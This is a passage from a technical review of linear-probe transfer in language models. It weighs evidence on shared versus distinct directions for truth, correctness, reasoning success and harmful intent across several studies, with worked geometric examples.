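This probe keeps the source's class difference but cancels the target's noise. In the two-dataset example, it equals B's own Fisher direction and restores the AUROC on B from 0.80 to 0.99, so the change in noise caused the entire drop.

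Suppose instead that the noise is uncorrelated with variance 1 in both datasets, but the mean difference is (2, 0) in A and (2, 2) in B. The combined probe reaches an AUROC of 0.92 on B, compared with 0.98 for B's own probe. Correcting for noise doesn't close this gap, because the probe lacks the part of the class difference that appears only in B. With real activations, the covariance would need regularising, and both probes should use the same regularisation.

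An AUROC clearly below 0.5 after transfer is a simpler sign that the mean difference has changed direction. If the direction were the same in both datasets, a Fisher probe trained on the source would give the target's positives a higher average score than its negatives, however much the noise changed. With roughly Gaussian scores, that should put the AUROC above 0.5.

For rhetorical questions, the cosines between the Twitter and Reddit mean-difference directions were also low. Neither changed noise nor the optimiser can explain this. The remaining explanations are the small Reddit sample, the separate compression of the two datasets and a real change in the mean difference. Comparing uncompressed mean differences from split halves would help distinguish between these explanations.

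The mean difference can undergo a real change even if the model represents the concept the same way, because it includes every property that differs on average between the two classes. If rhetorical questions are longer than informational ones in one dataset but not in the other, length contributes to the mean difference only in the first. Fel and colleagues say that the mean difference gives the concept's direction when other factors are controlled and the concept always moves activations the same way.

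Their work on sycophancy shows how much the choice of examples can matter. They built three mean-difference directions for giving in when a user challenges an answer. The first compared replies that stated a position, such as an apology or a disagreement, before giving the answer. The second used the same kind of pairs but only the letter of the answer, and the third compared two versions of the model. The first direction gave the strongest control over the model's behaviour. Steering with it could vary the share of answers that changed after a challenge from 90% to 0%.

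For Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues controlled the other factors by placing each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background. They then averaged the differences between the paired activations, which cancelled out the type of bird. An equivalent test for rhetorical questions would put the same question in two contexts of equal length, one that makes it rhetorical and one that makes it a request for information. If pairs written in each dataset's style gave parallel mean differences, the low cosine between the original directions would have to come from something other than the concept.

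## The case that transfer reveals a shared direction

The main argument that transfer reveals a shared direction is that a probe can separate the classes on a new dataset only if its output depends on something that also changes with the label there. Low cosine similarity between probes does little to weaken this argument, because probe weights also reflect the noise in each dataset, and directions more than 70 degrees apart can still transfer well. But successful transfer doesn't show that one direction is common to all the datasets, or what the shared part represents.

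### What above-chance transfer implies

Let w be the source probe's weights, Δμ_B the target's mean difference and σ the standard deviation of the transferred scores within a class. The separation is then w·Δμ_B/σ, and the formula for Gaussian scores gives

AUROC = Φ(w·Δμ_B / (√2·σ)).

Because σ is positive, AUROC is above 0.5 exactly when w·Δμ_B is positive, that is, when the probe direction and the target's mean difference are less than 90 degrees apart.

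A random direction also has a positive inner product half the time, so the size of the AUROC matters. Suppose the best possible probe on the target has a separation of 3. If the noise is equal in all 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a separation of about 0.05, which gives an AUROC of 0.51. If nearly all the variation lies in 25 dimensions, the typical separation is 0.6, so a random direction could easily have an AUROC of 0.66 or 0.34. A single transfer AUROC of 0.65 is therefore weak evidence of a shared direction when the activations vary along only a few directions. Many results on the same side of 0.5 are much stronger evidence, because random directions would give results on both sides.

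### Shapes and colours

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) relates transfer to the cosine between two mean differences. Its example uses red and blue squares and circles. The vector u_red is the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and u_blue is the same difference for blue shapes. The cosine between them, α, measures how similar the direction for shape is across the two colours.

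Their probe points along u_red, and they test it on blue shapes after moving its threshold to the midpoint between the two blue averages. The blue classes then lie α‖u_blue‖ apart along the probe, where ‖u_blue‖ is the length of u_blue. If σ_blue is the standard deviation of the scores within a blue class, the share of blue shapes that the probe misclassifies is approximately

error = Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / (2σ_blue)).

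The table gives this error and the matching AUROC when ‖u_blue‖ is three times σ_blue.

| Cosine α | Angle | Error on blue shapes | AUROC on blue shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.3 | 107° | 0.67 | 0.26 |

A cosine of 0.3 can give an AUROC of 0.74 if the classes are far enough apart. The error also depends on that distance and on the noise, so transfer can change even when the cosine doesn't.

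The rhetorical-question probes transferred better than their cosines alone would suggest. Reddit's mean-difference direction had an AUROC of about 0.8 on Reddit, and the Twitter direction had a cosine of 0.4 to it. If the noise were the same in every direction, the Twitter direction would reach an AUROC of only 0.63 on Reddit, but it reached 0.7 to 0.8. Either the scores vary less within each class along the Twitter direction, or compressing the two datasets separately lowered the cosine.

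Yang and colleagues also split each shape direction into a part that is the same for both colours and a part that reverses when the colour changes. If S is the shared part and C the colour-dependent part, u_red is proportional to S + C and u_blue to S − C. When S and C are perpendicular,

α = (‖S‖² − ‖C‖²) / (‖S‖² + ‖C‖²),

so the cosine is positive when the shared part is longer. With α = 0.3, the two shape directions are 73 degrees apart, but each is only 36 degrees from S. A probe along S would therefore work better on the other colour than a probe trained on one colour alone, provided the noise is similar in all directions.

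Two directions of equal length can always be split this way, even if they are perpendicular, so finding a shared part this way doesn't show that the model has a separate direction for shape. Using more contexts gives a stricter test, since many directions with pairwise cosines of 0.3 would each have a cosine of only about 0.55 with their average.

### Why training might align the directions

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some alignment. Yang and colleagues solved the training of a simple linear network whose inputs and targets both depend on shape and colour. Let ν be the squared length of the colour-dependent part divided by that of the shared part, with one value for the inputs and another for the targets. At the end of training, the cosine in the network's hidden layer is

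α = (1 − √(ν_input·ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input·ν_target)).

If either the inputs or the targets have no colour-dependent part, the cosine between the shape directions in the hidden layer is 1. If the cosine is instead 0.33 in the inputs and 0.96 in the targets, the formula gives 0.82 in the hidden layer, so training on a consistent target makes the shape directions much more parallel than in the inputs.

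Real networks align less closely. In a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on images of coloured shapes, the cosine levelled off well below 1. Their analysis also shows that networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a noisier target than a shape label.

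An experiment on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open-weight language model, provides some direct support for the link between cosine and transfer. Yang and colleagues used 18 bilingual concepts, such as English versus Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. They removed the nonlinear function from the last processing block before the activations they measured, which their theory predicts will make the concept directions more parallel. The cosine rose for all 18 concepts, and transfer improved or stayed the same for 17. The average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point, and removing the function may have affected the noise as well as the cosine.

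### Transfer across reasoning tasks

Mehrafarin and Konstas provide a much broader test with their reasoning probes, which distinguish "recovering" activations from "failed" ones. To measure transfer, they retrained each of the 25 probes on all of its task's questions and applied it to the other 24 tasks. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, AUROC was above 0.5 for 587 of the 600 pairs.

| Average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
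|---|---|---|
| Same task, new questions | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Different task, same type of reasoning | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Different task, different type of reasoning | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Position control, different task | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The 600 results aren't independent, since each probe appears in 24 of them, but 25 unrelated directions would be unlikely to produce so few results below 0.5. Converting the averages to separations suggests that a probe keeps a little over half of its in-domain separation on another task of the same type and a little over a third on a task of a different type.

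The last row of the table tests whether position in the chain could explain the transfer. Early activations lead to the correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the result. These probes could learn the success rate at each position but nothing else about which activations led to the correct answer. They barely transferred, so position explains little of the shared signal.

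The higher transfer between tasks with the same type of reasoning is also unlikely to be due to chance. None of 100,000 random reassignments of the types among the tasks produced as large a difference. But the types also differ in the form of their answers, since only the three arithmetic tasks have numeric ones. In Llama, transfer between the arithmetic tasks and the other types was 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 among the other types. The form of the answer could account for part of this gap.

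A separate experiment shows that a shared signal may do little to change the model's behaviour. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the recovering activations and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. They then turned the model's last activation before an immediate answer to point in the resulting direction. This raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they instead used the average of these directions over a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

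This result doesn't contradict the transfer results. A direction built from one question's recovering activations may carry information about that question's answer. Averaging over many questions would remove that information, but the resulting direction could still indicate that an activation contains a usable answer, even if it doesn't supply one. The experiment also doesn't test the probes' shared direction itself, because the task average subtracts only half of the failed average and so isn't a mean difference.

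### Transfer from a base model to its successors

Another kind of transfer keeps the prompts the same and changes the model. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to an instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model, both trained further from the same base. The distilled model had learned from reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

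The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. Many of the safe ones contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each combining safe prompts with unsafe ones that use similar words, and tested each probe on a group excluded from its training.

| | Distilled models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
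| Rotation of the mean difference | 30.5° to 35.1° | 17.1° to 33.6° |
| Change in AUROC on XSTest | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change in AUROC on OR-Bench | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The probes lost almost no AUROC, although the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Geometry explains much of this. If the noise is equal in all directions, a probe 30 degrees from the best direction keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation, which lowers an AUROC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The further-trained models were also slightly easier to probe than their base models, which offset some of the loss.

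On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. Tsatsos treats this gap as exploratory because it rests on four model families and did not appear consistently in the instruction-tuned models. One explanation is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) describes perpendicular directions as invisible to the probe, because moving an activation along them doesn't change its score.

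Lee and Kondor also prove that if two models give the same output scores for every input, then under standard conditions their final-layer activations are related by an affine map, which is an invertible linear transformation plus a shift. Two such models carry the same linearly readable information, but the corresponding directions could be at almost any angle, which limits what can be inferred from angles between models. For a probe to work unchanged on a second model, that model must carry the same information and also keep roughly the same coordinates. This is plausible here because the second model's training started from the base model's weights.

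The rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness either. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The experiment is good evidence that a direction can remain usable after further training, but weaker evidence that the direction represents harm. On OR-Bench, the base models' probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, so a shared correlate could explain part of the transfer.

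### Why transfer is a harder test than in-domain accuracy

A linear probe can be accurate on its own dataset even when the network has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain this with random features, which are nonlinear functions of the input with randomly chosen parameters. A weighted sum of enough random features can approximate a wide range of smooth functions, and a linear probe finds the weights. In their proof, doubling the number of features halves the bound on the average squared error. High accuracy may therefore show only that the activations are rich enough for a probe to recover the answer from them.

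This argument does not guarantee that the same weights will work on a different dataset, because the probe relies on how the random features combine on its training images. A change of visual style can alter each feature's response.

To test this, Kutluozen and colleagues generated two sets of 10,000 images, one showing an underwater world and the other a Western scene. Images in both sets contain four people and two animals whose positions follow the same layout, but the drawings look different. For each style, they trained linear probes to predict 12 position coordinates from the activations of DINOv3-B/16, an image network trained without labels. They then applied the probes to the other style, after subtracting each style's average activation. For comparison, they repeated the test on untrained copies of the network with random weights.

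| | Pretrained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in position explained, same style | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Correlation with true position, other style (two directions of transfer) | 0.38 and 0.53 | 0.07 and 0.10 |

Transfer distinguished the random network from the pretrained one much more clearly than in-domain accuracy did. Within one style, the random network did surprisingly well, with an explained variance of 0.66. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8, compared with 0.95 for the pretrained network. After the change of style, the random network's correlations fell almost to zero, while the pretrained network's fell by about half.

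In other networks, pretraining did not consistently improve transfer. For CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, the average correlation across styles was 0.34 with pretraining and 0.31 without it. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the untrained version transferred better, at 0.46 compared with 0.27 for the pretrained one. The two styles share a layout, so a network that preserves coarse information about where things are in an image may pass the test without any training.

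Probes on a wide random network can also predict well under a milder shift. In a simulation with two underlying variables, Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on central values and tested them on more extreme ones. With 1,024 random features, the probes still explained 89% of the variance.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat transfer as necessary but not sufficient for the structure they seek, in which the chosen factors account for most of the variation in the activations. Even the weaker claim of a shared direction needs a baseline. For rhetorical questions, one could train a classifier on word counts from Twitter and test it on Reddit. If it also reached an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8, the probe's transfer would be weak evidence of how the language model represents rhetoric.

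### Transfer without a common direction

A positive inner product is a much weaker condition than a shared direction. A probe can even transfer well when the two mean differences are perpendicular. In dataset A from the previous section, the mean difference is (2, 0), the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of +0.8 and the Fisher direction is (1, −0.8). If another dataset has the same noise but a mean difference of (0, −2), the inner product of that difference with dataset A's probe is 1.6, the separation is 2.67 and the AUROC is 0.97.

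In dataset A, the probe uses the second coordinate only to cancel noise, but in the new dataset the classes differ only in that coordinate. So the probe detects a feature that changes with the label in the new dataset but didn't distinguish the classes in dataset A. This can't happen with a mean-difference probe, which is one reason Yang and colleagues' result is easier to interpret than transfer between trained probes.

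Mean-difference probes have a different limitation when there are more than two datasets. Suppose three coordinates represent sarcasm, length and anger, each with independent noise of variance 1. Rhetorical questions are more sarcastic and longer in the first dataset, longer and angrier in the second, and more sarcastic and angrier in the third. Each difference is 2, so the mean differences are (2, 2, 0), (0, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 2).

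Each probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on its own dataset and 0.84 on both of the others. All six transfers succeed even though no property distinguishes the classes in all three datasets. A single probe with weights (1, 1, 1) would reach 0.95 on every dataset, so a good probe trained on pooled data wouldn't prove that a common property exists either. The same could be true of the 25 reasoning tasks, since probes may transfer between nearly every pair because different pairs share different properties. To find out what a pair shares, researchers would have to vary properties such as sarcasm, length and anger separately while keeping the label fixed.

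## The case for several distinct directions

A label such as "correct" may cover several properties that a model encodes separately. An answer can be correct because the model recalled a fact, found it in a passage or did the arithmetic correctly, and each of these could have its own direction in the activations. Probes would then transfer between similar tasks but not between different ones, and experiments on question answering largely show this pattern. In these experiments, a task's own probe also outperforms every weighted sum of the probes from six other tasks. So no single probe direction is best for every task, but the tasks could still share an axis along which correctness shifts the activations.

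Ying and colleagues list several papers that argue for "multiple, distinct notions of truth," but they also list others in which truth probes transferred widely.

### Seven tasks and their probes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer to a question was correct. They used seven datasets: NQ and SimpleQA (general knowledge), TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions that come with a passage), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) and GSM8K (harder math word problems). The model answered each question, a language model judge compared its answer with the reference, and the probe's input was the activation at the end of the model's answer. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. Phi 4 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and an earlier layer gave similar results.

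Probes trained on TriviaQA, NQ or SimpleQA transferred well to the other two datasets. The biology and mathematics probes mostly didn't transfer to other subjects, and probes from other subjects did badly on biology and mathematics.

The plain cosines followed a similar pattern, with a value above 0.7 between TriviaQA and NQ and below 0.5 for most other pairs. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and it is about 30 times the typical cosine between random directions in 3,584 dimensions. Azizian and colleagues call the lower values near-orthogonal, which seems too strong for pairs close to 0.5.

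Probe pairs with higher cosines also lost less AUROC under transfer, with a correlation of 0.59. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign that the geometry causes the losses, but a correlation can't establish that, and this one leaves about two thirds of the variation in the losses unexplained. The 42 transfers also involve only seven probes, so they are far from independent. Differences in noise, weights on low-variance dimensions and small training sets can all lower the plain cosine even when the concept's axis stays the same, so these cosines are weak evidence for separate notions of truth.

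### Sparse probes and separate clusters

Azizian and colleagues trained a second set of probes with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights to find out which coordinates each probe relied on. This penalty sets many weights to zero, and the coordinates with nonzero weights are called the probe's support. The sparse probes separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as the ordinary ones. Most pairs of supports overlapped by less than 15%, while the supports for TriviaQA and NQ overlapped by more than 30%.

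Nearly disjoint supports are not strong evidence on their own that probes use different features. When several coordinates carry almost the same information, the penalty tends to keep only a few of them, and which ones it keeps depends on small chance differences in the training sample. Suppose two coordinates have a correlation of 0.95, and each of two probes keeps a different one. The probes' supports don't overlap and their plain cosine is 0, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.95.

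A useful baseline would be the overlap between two sparse probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset. If that were also about 15%, the low overlap between tasks would not be evidence that the tasks differ. The higher overlap between TriviaQA and NQ suggests that the choice of coordinates isn't entirely arbitrary, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between other tasks is real.

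Azizian and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar points close together. Most tasks formed their own clusters, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was small by comparison. They suggest that this separation explains the failed transfer. However, a distance between clusters adds a constant to all of a task's scores, which doesn't change AUROC within that task. Correctness could still shift the activations in the same direction inside every cluster.

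### Combining the other tasks' probes

Two further tests check whether the other tasks together contain the direction needed for the target task. In the simpler one, Azizian and colleagues trained a single probe on six tasks and applied it to the seventh. For every held-out task, its AUROC was well below that of the probe trained on that task. The other test used a more flexible classifier, a mixture of 16 small neural networks with a gate that chose among them for each input. It did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

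Some signal did transfer. Azizian and colleagues also used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled examples, to choose a threshold for such pooled probes that was meant to accept at most 30% of incorrect answers. On average, the probes accepted 56% of correct answers and 25% of incorrect ones. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, those rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over tasks, but it is clearly above chance.

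The pooled probe might do badly simply because training gave the six tasks the wrong relative weights for the seventh. The second test, which we can call the span test, removes this explanation. Let θ₁, …, θ₆ be the weight vectors of the other six tasks' probes. The new probe must have the form

w = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆,

and training chooses the six numbers α and a bias using the target's own labels. It can therefore strengthen, ignore or reverse any of the six directions. The resulting probe still fell short of the target's own probe, although a probe trained on all seven tasks came close.

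This result is the paper's best evidence for distinct directions, because it measures performance instead of angles and the test favors the other tasks' probes. It rules out that all seven probes are noisy estimates of one weight vector that is best for every task. If they were, and each had a cosine of 0.5 with that vector, averaging six of them would cancel much of their error and raise the cosine to about 0.82. The combined probe should then have beaten the target's own probe, with its cosine of 0.5, provided the tasks had the same noise and similar amounts of training data.

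The span test doesn't exclude a shared axis for correctness, because the vectors it combines are filters, which depend on each task's noise. In the earlier two-dataset example, where only the noise changed, the best multiple of A's weights has an AUROC of 0.80 on B, while B's own probe reaches 0.99. Dataset B would therefore fail the span test even though both datasets share the concept's axis. With six tasks and thousands of dimensions, the noise can change in far more ways than combinations of six weight vectors can correct.

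Azizian and colleagues also describe the result as direct evidence that the directions are orthogonal, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. If six mutually perpendicular probes each had a cosine of 0.3 with the target's probe, the target direction's projection onto their span would have length 0.73. The combined probe could still fall short even though most of the target direction would lie inside the span.

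A version of the test that allows for changes in noise would combine the other tasks' mean differences and correct them with the target's own within-class covariance Σ_B:

w = Σ_B⁻¹(α₁Δμ₁ + α₂Δμ₂ + … + α₆Δμ₆).

If this probe also fell clearly short, and sampling error were too small to explain the gap, the target's classes would have to differ along a direction that no combination of the other six mean differences can produce. That would be much stronger evidence that "correct" refers to different properties in different tasks.

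### Mean differences for correct answers

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared mean differences directly in *Correctness Is a Direction*, although not in a span test. They gave a language model multiple-choice questions, pairing each question with each possible answer in turn. For every question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right answer. They averaged these differences over 50 questions to get a direction, which they used to choose the highest-scoring answer to new questions.

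Armstrong and colleagues computed directions for three benchmarks in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions; high-school biology questions from MMLU; and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Most cosines between these directions were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. The researchers conclude that the models have separate subspaces for different notions of a correct answer.

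These cosines compare mean differences, so they are more informative than cosines between trained probes. But the directions come from few questions, and the MMLU validation sets have only 10 to 30 per subject. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest length-adjusted probability. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the sentence that most plausibly continues a passage.

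| Test questions | Source of the direction | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | ARC-Challenge | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | +6.3 | −4.7 | −16.4 |

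The biology results count against the conclusion. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions are nearly perpendicular, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 points, while the biology direction did not improve it. The biology direction was probably too noisy, so its low cosine with the ARC direction is weak evidence about how the model represents correct answers in biology. The HellaSwag results are also hard to interpret, because in two of the three models even HellaSwag's own direction did worse than the model's probabilities.

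TruthfulQA gives better evidence for distinct directions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the TruthfulQA and ARC directions have a cosine of −0.016, although each works well on its own benchmark. Given how well both work, sampling error alone is unlikely to hide a close alignment between them. The difference between right and wrong answers seems to change in some way between the two benchmarks.

However, the change may be in the wrong answers. Armstrong and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA direction as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones, whereas a wrong answer to a science question is usually a different term or fact. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) states more generally that factors that occur with a concept in a small dataset can contaminate the direction found from it. The TruthfulQA direction could then combine a correctness component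 shared with the ARC direction and a much larger confidence component, so the cosine between the two directions would be low despite the shared component.

Format alone can also prevent transfer. Armstrong and colleagues used the ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. They attribute the failure to the form of the answers, which were longer and more varied than the short ARC ones. Both datasets ask factual questions, so the failure can be explained without separate notions of correctness.

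### Different directions for the same statements

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's direction often changes with the prompt even when the statements stay the same. Different directions therefore don't necessarily imply different notions of truth. The researchers trained logistic probes on true and false statements, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, with each statement either on its own or between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple statements about which country a city is in, the two probe directions were almost perpendicular in many layers.

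A meaningless opening had a similar but weaker effect. With "Green table running bright." before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the new direction's cosine with the original was still low in most layers. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question about correctness but left out the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the original. Much of the change therefore seems to come from reading the activation after an extra word, and that word probably doesn't give the model a second concept of truth.

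The layer matters as well. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", ranking almost every false negation above the true ones. Such a complete reversal means that the mean difference between true and false statements changed direction under negation, so truth and negation were not yet separate at these layers. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.10, at layer 12 they were equal, and by layer 16 the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share.

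Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth*, report a similar change with depth in four models. Truth directions for statements with and without added context were roughly orthogonal in early layers and converged in the middle ones. A study of a single layer could therefore find either one direction or two, depending on the layer. This matters less for the span test, which Azizian and colleagues ran on the last layer, long after the convergence on simple statements.

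Poulis and colleagues also compared tasks of different difficulty. Their hardest factual tasks require the model to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. The table shows AUROC for statements without added instructions.

| Training task | Test task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | Simple factual statements | 0.96 (layer 25) |
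| Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting over five cities | Counting over five cities | 0.82 |

A probe trained on equations such as 37 + 15 = 52 separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with separate directions for arithmetic and facts. Transfer failed between two tasks about the same kind of knowledge. The probe trained on the two-city task barely detected the signal in the five-city counting task, although a probe trained on the five-city task itself reached 0.82.

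Poulis and colleagues think the model can handle the two-city task without counting, by checking both cities directly. The two tasks may therefore involve different computations, and their results may lie along different directions. But the signal is also much weaker in the harder task. The truth direction accounts for 17% of the variance in activations for simple city statements and about 1% for the five-city lists. A small error in direction lowers AUROC much more when the classes are so close together. Poulis and colleagues add that harder statements are longer, and that the probes may rely on features that merely correlate with truth.

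In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much better transfer to question answering. They trained probes on simple true and false statements from six topics, including negated ones, and applied them to MMLU and TriviaQA in Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, the transferred probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. On TriviaQA, where the model wrote its own answers, keeping only the 80% of answers that a transferred probe classified as true raised accuracy from 55% to 64%.

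The difference from Azizian and colleagues' results may partly come from the training data. Training on both affirmative and negated statements from six topics forces the probe to ignore some cues that are specific to one topic or form. Model capability also mattered. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones from the same topic. The AUROC was above 0.5, the chance level, on all six topics in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct but on none in Llama-2-7B. Truth directions that look distinct in a small model may therefore be closer together in a stronger one. The studies by Azizian, Armstrong and Poulis all used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

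### Two directions for harmful intent

The direction can change even when the prompts and labels stay the same. Llorente-Saguer tested four instruction-tuned models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using two ways of turning a prompt's activations into one vector. One takes the activation at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt. The other, max-pooling, takes each coordinate's largest value across the tokens of the prompt's content.

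The directions from the two methods, max-pooling and last-token, were about 73 degrees apart on average. Each direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly on its own method's activations, with average AUROCs of 0.990 for max-pooling and 0.991 for last-token. On the other method's activations, the AUROCs were 0.983 and 0.940, respectively.

Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations and trained a new direction on what was left.

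| Activations | Direction removed | Average AUROC before | Average AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooled, chat format | Last-token direction | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Max-pooled, plain prompt | Its own mean difference | 0.987 | 0.598 |
| Last token, chat format | Its own mean difference | 0.993 | 0.780 |

Removing the last-token direction did not impair detection from max-pooled activations, with retrained AUROCs ranging from 0.949 to 0.997 across the four models. But AUROC fell sharply when Llorente-Saguer removed a method's own mean difference. (A second set of last-token results in the same paper gives lower values for two of the models, with an average of 0.71.) He concludes that each method concentrates the harm signal along one direction, which depends on the method.

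The AUROC drops in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they seem that the label's information is concentrated in one direction. Removing the mean difference makes the two classes' average activations identical on the training data, no matter what the label is or how many features carry it, so a linear probe has little left to use. AUROC can remain above chance because the distributions may still differ in shape, and because about two fifths of the test prompts come from datasets that were not used to find the direction.

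The recovery in the first row mostly follows from the angle between the two mean differences. If they are 73 degrees apart, removing the component of one along the other leaves about 96% of its length. Llorente-Saguer measured between 89% and 98% for max-pooled activations in chat format.

Together, the results show that a high AUROC doesn't pick out one direction, but they don't establish that there are two concepts. Suppose a model represents a single concept in two coordinates. Harmful prompts raise both coordinates by 2, and each coordinate has independent noise with variance 1. A probe that uses only the first coordinate is perpendicular to one that uses only the second, yet both have an AUROC of 0.92. A probe that uses both coordinates reaches 0.98.

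Max-pooling alone can also rotate a direction. Suppose harmful content raises the first coordinate by 2 and lowers the second by 2 at the last token, while other tokens stay at zero. The last-token difference is (2, −2). Max-pooling keeps the largest value of each coordinate across tokens, so the drop in the second disappears and the difference becomes (2, 0). The two directions are 45 degrees apart, although they come from the same change in activations.

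Redundancy on a much larger scale occurs in models trained on video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) describes repeatedly training a probe for a physical variable and removing its direction, until a new probe performed at chance. Variables such as speed and direction of motion took up many orthogonal directions, though speed is surely one concept. The count may be too high, since removing a probe's weights can leave much of the concept's pattern behind. But steering experiments independently supported the idea that the model spreads a variable across many directions. Steering the direction of motion along one probe's direction left an error of more than 80 degrees, while steering along all the probes' directions at once reduced the error to less than half a degree.

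It is still reasonable to think that the harm label covers two concepts. An instruction-tuned model usually refuses harmful prompts, so a probe trained to detect harm may instead detect that the model is about to refuse. Researchers have used the last-token method to find a direction that controls refusal, and the public "abliterated" versions of these models have had that direction removed from their weights. Llorente-Saguer found that max-pooled activations separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in the abliterated models, with AUROCs at most 0.007 lower, so the models can still recognize harm when refusal is disabled.

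This evidence comes from changing the model, and the 73-degree angle adds little to it. Llorente-Saguer says that he can't tell from his measurements whether the two methods give different views of one feature or find separate features. It would help to test harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. If one direction followed harm and the other followed refusal on those prompts, there would be good reason to treat the directions as two concepts.

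## The case for general and specific directions side by side

A language model may have some directions that separate true from false statements in many kinds of text, and others that do so in only one kind. If so, the experiments that found a shared direction and those that found distinct ones could both be right. Ying and colleagues proposed this in February 2026 as the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. They argue that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that the model lacks a general direction, since training on a single dataset may not find it. Successful transfer doesn't rule out specific directions either. Their experiments support both points. However, their general direction may not be a single feature of the model, because a probe trained on many datasets at once can add several features together.

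### How both kinds of direction can coexist

A domain here means one kind of truth or lying. In a hypothetical example, true and false statements differ on average by (2, 1) in domain A and by (2, −1) in domain B, with independent noise of variance 1 on each coordinate.

| Probe direction | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference from A, (2, 1) | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| General, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
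| Specific to A, (1, 2) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Specific to B, (1, −2) | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The mean difference computed on A mixes the general direction with the one specific to A, so training only on A would not isolate either.

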